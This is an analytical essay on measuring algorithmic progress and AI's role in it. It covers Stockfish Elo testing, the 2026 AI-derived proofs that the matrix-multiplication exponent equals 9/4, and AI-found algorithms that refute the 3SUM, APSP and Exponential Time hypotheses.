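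Gurobi said it left because many of the test sets were too small by current standards and the organisers lacked the time or resources to check solutions thoroughly and detect solvers tuned too closely to the test. It was especially concerned about vendors who use machine learning for such tuning. Gurobi had an obvious interest in the matter, but the concern is reasonable. A program with hundreds of settings can become much faster on 240 known problems without becoming faster on other people's problems, and automated tuning makes this easy. Mittelmann puts the rows and columns of each problem in random order, which makes it harder for a solver to recognise a problem it has seen before but does less to stop a vendor from choosing settings that suit those 240 problems.

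## Stockfish's Elo against a frozen opponent

Stockfish still has independent testing, which Gurobi has lost. The website Next Chess Move plays 20,000 games between each new development version and Stockfish 15, which was released in April 2022. Because this opponent never changes, only improvements in the newer program can raise the score. From these results, METR concluded that Stockfish gained about 675 Elo between 2013 and 2026, or about 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. Three weeks after METR's survey, the project released Stockfish 19, which had gained almost as much in seven months as Stockfish 18 had in 17 months.

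### From ratings to scores

If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 50 points gives an expected score of 57%, a lead of 100 gives 64% and a lead of 200 gives 76%. At 675 points, the stronger player should score 98%. Testers use the formula in reverse, to turn a score into a rating difference:

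D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

Elo measures playing strength, but it can be translated into computation. In its announcement of version 17, the Stockfish team estimates that the new version can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 with roughly the same quality. Version 14 came out in July 2021 and version 17 in September 2024, so the computation needed for a given quality of play halved every 15 months or faster. That is a little faster than the 55% a year that Erdil and colleagues calculated for an earlier period.

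### What 20,000 games can measure

Each engine gets 30 seconds per game plus 0.3 seconds per move, and runs on eight processor threads. METR describes the tests as running on one machine, but Next Chess Move spreads them over five nearly identical ones. The engines play every opening twice, once from each side.

In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230922-1726* (2023), for example, a September 2023 version of Stockfish won 6,771 games, drew 9,667 and lost 3,562. Its score was 58.0%, which the formula converts to a lead of 56.2 Elo, with a 95% margin of error of 2.3. Playing each opening from both sides narrows the margin because any advantage in the starting position cancels out. If the 20,000 games were independent, the margin would be about 3.5.

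The table gives results for five versions. Game-pair Elo is a second measure, explained below. The first and fourth rows combine batches of about 500 games from Next Chess Move.

| Version of | Games | Elo above Stockfish 15 | Game-pair Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2023 | 16,484 | 35 ± 3 | 70 ± 5 |
| 22 September 2023 | 20,000 | 56 ± 2 | 114 ± 5 |
| 2 September 2025 | 20,000 | 106 ± 2 | 232 ± 6 |
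| 28 January 2026 | 4,000 | 121 ± 5 | 275 ± 14 |
| 1 September 2026 | 500 | 131 ± 13 | 307 ± 43 |

From February 2023 to January 2026, Stockfish gained about 30 Elo a year on this scale, well below METR's average of 50. If the total since 2013 is 675, the 2013 program must be roughly 545 points weaker than Stockfish 15, so the pace before 2022 was about 60 a year. Progress therefore seems to have halved, though some of that slowdown may come from the scale itself.

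### How the scale bends

One percentage point of score corresponds to 7 Elo near an even score, 19 Elo at 90% and 37 Elo at 95%. A small error in the score therefore becomes a large error in the rating when one engine wins nearly every game. The 2013 program should score only about 4% against Stockfish 15, so its rating is much less certain than a recent version's. This isn't yet a problem for the newest versions, since the margin of error for 20,000 games was no larger in 2025 than in 2023.

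Draws shrink the measured Elo gap between strong engines, which rarely lose from a balanced position. If 90% of games end in draws and the better engine wins all the others, it scores 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo, however much better it is. Testers get around this by starting games from unbalanced openings, in which one side, usually White, already has a clear advantage. More games then have a winner, and the Elo gaps between engines widen again.

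But unbalanced openings also limit the Elo lead that can be measured. A much stronger engine typically wins from the good side and draws from the bad side, scoring 1½ points out of 2. If every pair of games ended that way, it would score 75%, which is a lead of 191 Elo. A larger lead requires winning from the bad side too. In September 2025, Stockfish already had a win and a draw in 61% of pairs, but it won both games in fewer than 1%.

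If a new engine gets a win and a draw in half of all pairs and ties the rest, it leads by 89 Elo. If the next version turns half of the tied pairs into a win and a draw, the lead grows to 137, and if the version after that does the same, it grows to 163. The gains shrink from 89 to 48 to 26, although each version eliminated half of the remaining ties.

Game-pair Elo avoids this limit by treating each pair of games as a single contest, which the engine with more points wins. On that scale, Stockfish gained about 70 points a year between February 2023 and January 2026. The annual rate was 77 points over the first seven months, 60 over the next two years and 105 over the last five months, so there is less sign of a slowdown.

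Independent rating lists show how much the measured gain depends on test conditions. The Stockfish project reports that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo over version 17. Computer Chess Index (2026), which uses more balanced openings, puts the gain at 31 points in games of 8 seconds a side, 10 in games of 60 seconds and 27 in games of 144 seconds, all with a small increment per move. SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's competition in which 73% of Stockfish 18's games were draws, found a difference of 3 points, within its margin of error.

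### The neural network of 2020

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula written and tuned by hand. The developers then added NNUE, a neural network that evaluates them more accurately. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update the previous result instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

Stockfish 11, the last release without the network, was 50 Elo stronger than its predecessor after almost 14 months of work. Stockfish 12 came out less than eight months later. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that matches on Chess.com's computers confirmed the 130-point estimate from development tests. The line in the Chessprogramming wiki's chart of 40,000-game tests rises sharply just after the developers merged the network.

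Ratings from Computer Chess Index also cover the years before and after the change. The table converts them into Elo per year.

| Versions | Period | 8-second games | 60-second games | 144-second games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | Nov 2016 – Jan 2020 | 39 | 32 | 41 |
| 11 to 12 | Jan – Sep 2020 | 269 | 168 | 144 |
| 12 to 15 | Sep 2020 – Apr 2022 | 83 | 72 | 43 |
| 15 to 18 | Apr 2022 – Jan 2026 | 24 | 6 | 17 |

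The network caused a jump in Elo at all three speeds. In the two faster kinds of game, progress was then about twice as fast as before for another year and a half, while developers improved the network. After that it fell below the old rate, at least partly because more and more games from balanced openings end in draws. A breakpoint test would find a change in 2020, but AI was only part of the product. People developed the technique for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and adapted it for Stockfish.

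### How developers test a patch

A typical patch, or proposed change to the code, adds far less than a new network does, often only 1 or 2 Elo. The developers detect such gains with Fishtest, a system that spreads test games over computers lent by volunteers. The patched program plays the current one until the results clearly favour one of two hypotheses, for example that the patch adds nothing or that it adds 2 points. (Fishtest counts these in normalised Elo, which divides an engine's advantage by the scatter of the results, so that draws and openings distort it less.) As the games come in, Fishtest calculates

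LLR = ln(probability of the results if the patch adds 2 points / probability if it adds nothing)

The patch passes when the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) reaches 2.94 and fails when it drops to −2.94. Since e^2.94 is about 19, the test stops when the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. This keeps the chance of a wrong decision to about 5% if either hypothesis is exactly true. A very good or very bad patch needs few games, so Fishtest spends most of its time on close cases.

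The September 2023 version in the earlier example contained a new network that went through four such tests. The network was larger and made the engine about 12% slower. It failed after 13,184 games at 10 seconds a side, and again after 64,248 three-minute games. It passed in one-minute games on eight threads, where the engine can examine more positions. It won 23,372 of those 90,630 games and lost 23,033, a gain of about 1.3 Elo. It then passed a stricter test of 137,804 games under the same conditions. Next Chess Move's 20,000 games could not have detected a gain that small.

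Even changes that shouldn't affect play can take a lot of testing. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230507-2032* (2023) records a small code cleanup that needed 282,976 games to show that it did no significant harm.

For version 15, Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about one in 65. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year. By version 16, the project could use tens of thousands of processor cores at once. Fishtest, the project's testing system, also records failed attempts, so Erdil and colleagues could use it to estimate research effort.

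With so many attempts, some worthless patches will pass by luck. Patches normally have to pass twice, first in fast games and then in slower ones, which cuts a worthless patch's chance of passing from 5% to about 0.25%. If 12,800 of the patches had been worthless, about 32 would still have passed. Adding up the gains measured for individual patches would therefore exaggerate progress. A match between the finished program and a frozen opponent avoids this problem because it measures all the changes together in new games.

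### Seventeen months, then seven

The table shows Stockfish's apparent rate of improvement, calculated by dividing each announced gain by the time since the previous major release. The dates come from Computer Chess Index, except for version 19's official release date, which comes from Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026).

| Version | Released | Announced gain | Months since last major version | Elo per year |
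|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 June 2023 | up to 50 | 14.4 | 42 |
| 17 | 6 September 2024 | up to 46 | 14.3 | 39 |
| 18 | 31 January 2026 | up to 46 | 16.8 | 33 |
| 19 | 5 September 2026 | up to 44 | 7.1 | 74 |

Stockfish's rate of Elo gain more than doubled with version 19, the first release after METR's January 2026 breakpoint. This appears to be the kind of acceleration METR was looking for.

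The engine tester Stefan Pohl explained in a forum thread (Uski, 2026, *SF18 finally coming*) that, as far as he understood, a new major version comes out once it leads the last one by 100 points of normalised Elo. That would explain why the gains are similar in size, and it would mean that the pace of progress can be judged only from the time between releases. "Up to" also means that each figure is the best result from several kinds of test.

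Next Chess Move tested versions of Stockfish from just before both releases. Its results for 28 January 2026 put the program 121 Elo above Stockfish 15, and its *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) puts the lead at 131. The gain over seven months was therefore 10 Elo, with a margin of error of about 14. Stockfish would have gained 16 Elo at its average pace since September 2023, and 33 at twice that pace. On the game-pair scale, it gained 32 ± 46, compared with 40 at the average pace and 81 at twice that pace.

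Both results are below the old pace, and both ranges end below a doubling, though the game-pair range only just does. The evidence is thin because the September version had played only 500 games, all on one machine. The ordinary Elo scale may also understate the gain, since by then 72% of pairs were already a win and a draw. A full set of 20,000 games would greatly reduce the uncertainty, and a newer frozen opponent, such as Stockfish 18, would avoid most of the compression.

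Version 19 did beat version 18 by the announced 44 points in at least one kind of test, but version 18 seems to have been released in the middle of a burst of progress. Its main new feature was "threat inputs", which tell the network directly which pieces are under attack. In the forum thread, John Kominek said in mid-January that the developers had had a couple of months to tune the engine around them. The new inputs must therefore have arrived late in the 17-month gap, and some of the improvements that followed went into version 19. In Next Chess Move's series, the pace had already risen from 26 Elo a year between September 2023 and September 2025 to about 38 between then and January 2026.

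Taken as a single release, versions 18 and 19 of Stockfish gained up to 90 Elo points in 24 months, or 45 a year, only slightly more than the 42 and 39 a year for versions 16 and 17. Stockfish 17.1, an interim release, gained points at a similar rate, up to 20 in just under seven months, or about 36 a year.

Version 19 also gained strength from several changes that the developers could have made without AI doing any of the research. They list new inputs for pairs of pawns, the removal of a second, smaller network that had played some positions badly, and a training method that prepares the network for having its weights rounded. They trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, and re-evaluated them all with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, another open-source engine. For version 18, they had used over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations.

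Next Chess Move holds the computation used during a game fixed, but not the computation used to train the network or to evaluate its training data. A network that is better only because its developers used more computation to train it counts as software progress in the series. More donated computing time would have a similar effect, since developers could test more ideas each month. The announcements of versions 18 and 19 don't give the number of tests or games, so they don't show whether effort per month rose.

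### Patches with a language model's help

The 0.6% speedup credited to a language model in July 2026 amounts to a little under 1 Elo, at Erdil and colleagues' rate of about 99 Elo per doubling of speed. That is about two weeks of progress at the recent pace, and many patches that people write gain about as much.

Stockfish development continued after METR's survey. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records a new network from 19 August, trained with a different optimizer. The network is slightly slower but evaluates positions better, which helps in long games. A change on 1 September altered only the evaluations shown to users. The announcement of version 19 on 5 September doesn't mention language models.

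That silence is weak evidence. A December 2024 copy of Stockfish's contribution guide had no section on AI-written code. Unless the project has since added a rule, contributors can decide whether to mention that a language model helped them. Fishtest can't show whether one did, because it only measures how well a patch plays.

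## The matrix-multiplication exponent

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows as they get larger. METR's survey, published on 14 August 2026, correctly found that progress in lowering the exponent had not accelerated and that AI had not contributed to it. By the end of November, AI had lowered the exponent by about 50 times as much as people had between 2010 and 2024, and had proved that it can go no lower.

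### Strassen's trick

The schoolbook method computes each entry of the product by multiplying a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, number by number, and adding the results. The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications, so the total is n³. For example, if two 2 × 2 matrices have the entries a, b, c, d and e, f, g, h (top row first), the top right entry of their product is af + bh. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the total is eight.

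In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that nobody could manage with fewer than eight and instead found a way to do it with seven, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021). Strassen's method gets the top right entry from

a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af + bh

This still takes two multiplications, but the method reuses both products, a(f − h) in the bottom right entry and (a + b)h in the top left. With similar sharing elsewhere, seven products are enough for all four entries.

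The letters can also stand for blocks of numbers. A 4 × 4 matrix consists of four 2 × 2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven block multiplications. Each of those takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of 64. Every time n doubles, the work grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8. At 1,024 rows, after ten doublings, the count is 282 million instead of 1,074 million. In general it is

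7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.807

The method needs extra additions, but adding two large blocks takes far fewer steps than multiplying them. The additions therefore change only the constant in front of n^2.807.

The exponent, usually written ω (omega), is the lowest power of n that algorithms can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries to fill in. Each record is a proof that ω is no higher than some number.

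### The records from 1969 to 2026

The table condenses the list in Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, and adds OpenAI's two results.

| Year | Found by | ω is at most | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 | 0.011 |
| 1979 | Bini and others | 2.7799 | 0.016 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 0.258 |
| 1982 | Romani; Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.4955 | 0.026 |
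| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | 0.017 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 0.104 |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3737 | 0.0018 |
| 2012–2024 | Six further records | 2.371339 | 0.0024 |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind and university researchers | 2.371177 | 0.00016 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | 0.113 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 0.008 |

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations. The logarithm of that number is ω × log n, so for a fixed n, a chart of ω with a linear scale already shows efficiency on a logarithmic scale. For matrices with a million rows, and ignoring constants, the records from 1969 to 1990 cut the work by a factor of 390, or about 25% a year. The records from 1990 to 2024 cut it by a factor of 1.06, or less than 0.2% a year.

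The exponent has never fallen steadily. The records of 1981 and 1990 account for more than four-fifths of the fall between 1969 and 1990. Researchers then spent decades refining the laser method, which Strassen introduced in the 1980s as an indirect way of designing algorithms.

### The record that came three days after the survey

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the bound to 2.371177 on 17 August in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and the others include Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who held earlier records.

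The last stage of the laser method is a search for good values of many adjustable numbers. Any values that satisfy the constraints prove a bound, so a better search gives a better record without new theory. Dupont and colleagues enlarged the search from about 25,000 numbers to 7 million and ran it with machine-learning tools, which lowered the bound on the exponent by 0.000097. They then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs and repeatedly improve them, to refine the search program. This brought the total reduction to 0.000162, about 40% of which came from AlphaEvolve.

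This was AI's first contribution to the exponent, but it didn't change the pace. The three records before it had lowered the exponent by 0.00099, 0.00031 and 0.00021, so the gains were shrinking and the new one was the smallest of the four. Zadeh's own paper, dated 6 October, gained a further 0.000018 with a more compact search. By then OpenAI had a proof from September that ω is below 2.258, and its proof of 9/4 came out at almost the same time as Zadeh's result. (Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, gives the date as 2 October, while Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, gives 6 October.)

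### How polynomials lead to 9/4

OpenAI said that an unnamed internal model had produced the October proof (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). The 13-page proof relies on an abstract theory of Strassen's, but mathematicians soon rewrote it in simpler terms. This account mostly follows *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues 2026).

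It helps to ask how many schoolbook multiplications a given number of multiplications can replace. With m multiplications, the best possible algorithm can handle matrices of about m^(1/ω) rows. The schoolbook method would need the cube of that, m^(3/ω). So if some trick lets m multiplications do the work of s schoolbook ones in matrix products, then

s ≤ m^(3/ω), and so ω ≤ 3 × log m / log s

Strassen's trick of 1969 has m = 7 and s = 8, which gives log₂ 7 again.

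Another of Strassen's tricks, from the 1980s, multiplies a list of three numbers by a single number and also computes the sum of its entry-by-entry products with a second list. The schoolbook method needs 3 + 3 = 6 multiplications. Strassen's trick needs four, with an error that can be made arbitrarily small, which is good enough for bounding the exponent. Both halves of the task are small matrix products, but they share the first list. The laser method can keep at most one of the pieces that share an input, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's October results. OpenAI's proof separates such pieces and keeps them all. With four multiplications (m = 4) in place of six (s = 6), this gives a bound on ω of 2.321. Doğan and colleagues point out that this simple example beats every record set with the laser method.

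Polynomials lead to an even lower bound because they are cheap to multiply. If one polynomial has j coefficients and the other has k, their product has j + k − 1. An algorithm can evaluate both polynomials at j + k − 1 points, multiply each pair of values, and find the polynomial that passes through the results. That takes j + k − 1 multiplications instead of jk. (Multiplying by fixed numbers doesn't count, for the same reason that additions don't.)

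A single polynomial multiplication can also do several jobs at once. Let ε be a tiny number and multiply

(a₀ + a₁z) × (p + εq₀z + εq₁z² + tz³)

| Power of z | Coefficient in the product |
|---|---|
| 1 | a₀p |
| z | a₁p + εa₀q₀ |
| z² | ε(a₀q₁ + a₁q₀) |
| z³ | a₀t + εa₁q₁ |
| z⁴ | a₁t |

As ε shrinks, the first two rows approach the list (a₀, a₁) times p, and the last two approach the same list times t. The middle row contains only terms with ε, so dividing it by ε gives a₀q₁ + a₁q₀ exactly. The schoolbook method would need six multiplications to compute these three results, but the polynomial product has five coefficients and takes five multiplications. The third result fits because p and t leave the middle coefficient empty.

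The same trick works for longer polynomials. Multiplying a polynomial with k coefficients by one with 4k − 1 can replace three multiplications of polynomials with k coefficients each, although one of the three products comes out rearranged. So if one k-by-k product can replace S schoolbook multiplications, lengthening one of its polynomials to 4k − 1 coefficients raises that number to at least 3S.

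OpenAI also proved that each extra coefficient adds no more than the one before. The first of the roughly 3k extra coefficients must therefore add at least the average, 2S/3k. Lengthening both polynomials by one coefficient adds about twice that, or 4S/3k. This means that whenever k grows by 1%, S grows by at least about 4/3 of 1%, so S grows at least as fast as k^(4/3). Since a k-by-k product takes 2k − 1 multiplications,

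k^(4/3) ≤ (2k − 1)^(3/ω)

For very large k this can hold only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means ω ≤ 9/4.

### From a proof to an algorithm

OpenAI's October argument proves that fast algorithms exist but does not construct one. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026), both written by the end of that month, give explicit versions.

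Pass's version starts with many polynomials P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, all to be multiplied by the same polynomial A. The algorithm multiplies A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, instead of by each polynomial in turn. When it shifts the results by the right number of places and adds them up, everything cancels except the first and last products, which have an empty gap between them. The algorithm can read off the first product and work out the others from the differences. The gap has room for part of one more product, marked with ε as in the small example. So c multiplications give c + 2 results, and each difference is only one coefficient longer than the original polynomials.

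By repeating this in many variables and rounds, Pass gets a fixed recipe for multiplying block matrices. The algorithm applies the recipe recursively, as Strassen's does with seven products. The exponent depends on c. According to Pass's formula, c = 2 gives an exponent of 3, the same as the schoolbook method. The exponent can get close to 2.367 with c = 10, just below the laser method's best, and close to 2.261 with c = 100. It approaches 9/4 only as c grows without limit.

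*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field (a number system with the usual four operations). It also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients could push the bound below 9/4, which left open whether a different method could do better.

### What the lower bound rules out

On 24 November OpenAI published a 111-page proof that ω is at least 9/4. As Maier explains, any procedure that multiplies two n × n matrices by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. The best earlier lower bounds were only multiples of n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², so ω could still have been 2, as many researchers believed. Aaronson, a computer scientist who had doubted that ω was 2, was less surprised by the value than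 that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2.

The proof works by contradiction. If an algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, one could apply it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. The network would end up smaller than OpenAI separately proved possible, so no such algorithm exists.

The number 9/4 comes from geometry. Matrix multiplication involves three matrices (the two inputs and the result), and each pair shares one index. The proof treats the resources needed to share an index as a distance. In the critical arrangement, which *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) also describes, the three matrices sit at the tips of a tripod with arms of length 1. Each pair is 2 apart, so the three distances add up to 6. Sharing one bit among all three matrices requires 8/3 in the same units, and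 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4.

OpenAI also formalized the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts every operation, and proves that the exponent is exactly 9/4 over every field. It does not cover programs that divide, or the exact bound n^(9/4)/2. Leaving out division matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite fields, an algorithm can avoid division without increasing the exponent.

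The new bound hardly affects small matrices. Below about 625 rows, 2.5n² is larger than n^(9/4)/2, so Bläser's older bound is stronger. For 4 × 4 matrices, the new lower bound is only 12 multiplications, far fewer than any known method uses. Some rectangular products also don't need the extra operations. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n² × n matrix by an n × n² matrix takes hardly more than n⁴ operations, which is close to the minimum because the answer has n⁴ entries.

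### Why computers don't get faster

The exponent fell by 0.121 between August and October, from 2.371177 to 2.25. That is about 50 times the total drop from 2010 to 2024. Most of it came from the September result, but even the last step, from 2.258 to 2.25, was more than three times the 2010–2024 total. The table shows the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices with a million rows each, ignoring constant factors.

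| Method | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1,000,000 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.8074 | 70,000 trillion |
| Record of 2010 | 2.3737 | 175 trillion |
| Record of 2024 | 2.371339 | 169 trillion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 32 trillion |

On this count, fourteen years of human records cut the work by 3%, and the results from autumn 2026 cut it to about a fifth. But the count leaves out constant factors, which are so large that Pass calls the explicit algorithm "galactic". The new method saves a factor of n^0.75 over the schoolbook method. If its constant were a trillion times larger, it would be faster only for matrices with more than 10¹⁶ rows, far beyond what any computer can store. The laser-method records are impractical for the same reason.

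This makes the exponent an odd member of METR's seven series. A faster NanoGPT program or a better Stockfish saves computing time as soon as it is released. A lower exponent saves operations only at matrix sizes that nobody will ever use, so this series tracks what people and AI can prove about algorithms.

AI's earlier successes with matrix multiplication were on small, fixed sizes. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 of the 54 sizes tested and matched it for 38. Applied recursively to blocks, the 48-multiplication method has an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.792. That would have been a record in 1978, but a lower exponent was known by 1979.

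### A series with no records left

METR was right in August that the series looked flat, but that was weak evidence about what AI could do. In the years before the survey, records had come one or two years apart, so seven months without one would not have been unusual even if the pace had doubled. If the 2010–2024 trend had continued, the bound would have taken about 700 years to reach 9/4.

Researchers had kept improving one method while a better one remained undiscovered, so the stall near 2.37 also didn't show that improvements had become extremely hard to find. Maier suggests that the old methods stalled there because the true value is not 2, but that can be only part of the reason, since the exponent still had 0.12 to fall. Once OpenAI's model had found a way to separate pieces that share an input, a trick from the 1980s was enough to reach 2.321. This result doesn't fit the apple-picking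 model, in which AI agents find the easy improvements and leave the hard ones to people, because people had failed to find this one for decades.

The jump doesn't establish a new rate of progress. It came from one line of argument in about two months, and OpenAI's two results are too closely related to count as independent records. Schönhage's 1981 improvement, made before AI could help, was also twice as large. The evidence for AI's role is mainly who found the proof, and the shape of the curve adds little. One success also can't show how often such a model fails on other open problems. That requires looking at other results, including those AI systems produced elsewhere in complexity theory that autumn.

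More data from this series can't settle the matter, because the exponent has reached its proved minimum. A survey in 2028 would find no new records, and a careless analyst might conclude that AI progress had stopped. Anyone who keeps such charts should mark the series as finished in November 2026 and exclude later years from any average.

Researchers could also track other matrix-multiplication records that can still improve, such as the fewest known multiplications for small fixed sizes, or the smallest matrix for which a method beats the schoolbook one in practice. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) notes that even the 3 × 3 case is not fully solved. But these records are whole numbers, so they too could stay flat for years and then improve suddenly.

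## Running-time records and hardness assumptions in complexity theory

Theorists track the fastest known algorithms for hundreds of problems besides matrix multiplication. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems broke many of these records within weeks and refuted several long-held assumptions about what algorithms could never do. By a simple count, this is a huge acceleration, but the count depends heavily on what one treats as a record, and the new algorithms have made almost no program faster.

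### The pace from 1940 to 2019

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, made the broadest survey of the earlier pace. They took problems from 57 textbooks in 11 branches of computer science and traced the algorithms through more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each containing those that solve one problem exactly. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if it took fewer steps in the worst case, ignoring constant factors. They left out methods that only save memory or spread the same work over more processors.

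Sherry and Thompson's 113 algorithm families had 163 improvements after their first algorithms, an average of 1.44 each, or about two a year for the whole collection. In the 1970s, 34% of the families already known improved at least once, but the share fell in later decades. Some algorithms were already optimal. Sherry and Thompson also suggest that the easy ideas may have run out, or that researchers may have moved to approximate methods.

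The gains were very uneven. Just under half of the families gained little or nothing, while about 14% gained more than 1,000% a year, mostly because an algorithm whose steps grew exponentially with the size of the problem, n, was replaced by one whose steps grew only as a power of n. The median family gained 15% a year on problems with a million items. One of the large gains was in finding the stretch of a list of n numbers with the largest sum. The first algorithm, in 1977, took about n³ steps, and by 1982 there was one that took about n, which is a trillion times fewer for a list of a million numbers.

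A typical family has improved only once or twice, too few times to show a change in pace, so an analyst has to pool many families.

### Three numbers and all the shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of n places, and its textbook algorithm takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had sped up both, but only by factors that grow more slowly than any positive power of n.

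Theorists used this failure to argue that many other problems were hard. If a fast algorithm for some problem B would also give a fast algorithm for 3SUM, and 3SUM has none, then B has none either. They made such arguments, called reductions, from both 3SUM and shortest paths.

On 5 October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams) refuted the hardness assumptions for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). It lowered the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

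Both results come from one algorithm for a different task. The input is two groups of N people each, a small club of D members, and a list of pairs with one person from each group. For each listed pair, the algorithm counts the club members whom both people know. If the list has N²/√D pairs, checking them one by one takes D steps per pair, or N²√D in total. A single matrix multiplication gives the counts for all N² possible pairs in slightly more than N² steps, but most of those pairs aren't on the list. The new algorithm takes only about N²/D^0.063 steps. It builds on a matrix-multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. That method splits the work into branches, and the new algorithm skips every branch that isn't needed for any listed pair.

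The existing reductions then turn this algorithm into one for 3SUM and one for shortest paths, but lose some of the saving. An intermediate problem has an exponent of 2.9983, a saving of 0.0017. The saving is half as large for 3SUM and a third as large for shortest paths. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that a more direct route would preserve the full saving for shortest paths. They also left out slightly better algorithms because these were much more complicated. The published exponents therefore partly reflect a choice about how to present the result.

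An internal Claude model at Anthropic found the algorithm in one session, with 16 million tokens of output and no human input. An employee had given it a different task, to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. In September Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay them. The two researchers simplified and strengthened the algorithm, replaced the model's reduction with published ones and worked out further consequences. They had previously tried similar ideas with other matrix-multiplication methods and failed.

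### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to set n true-or-false variables so that they satisfy a list of rules, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, and the best earlier algorithms took about 1.31^n. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least c^n steps for some fixed c above 1. If this is true, each extra variable multiplies the work by at least c on average, however good the algorithm.

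OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) gives the new running time as roughly e^(n/√log n). The factor by which each extra variable multiplies the running time now shrinks towards 1 as n grows, though very slowly. The result also refutes the stronger version of the hypothesis, which concerns rules of any length.

Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The algorithm also counts how many settings satisfy the rules, which is a harder task. Both companies' results have computer-checked proofs in Lean.

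People did more of the work after OpenAI's discovery than the announcement alone would suggest. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and outside experts as shepherds who help others understand them. For 3-SAT, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to take on this role, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, reports that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication and plans to write a fully human-readable proof.

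### Minimum spanning trees

If each link in a network has a weight, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight. Any algorithm needs about m steps just to read all m possible links. Algorithms that make random choices reached that limit in the 1990s. For deterministic algorithms, which make no random choices, the best proven bound was m × α, where α is a function that grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network that could physically exist.

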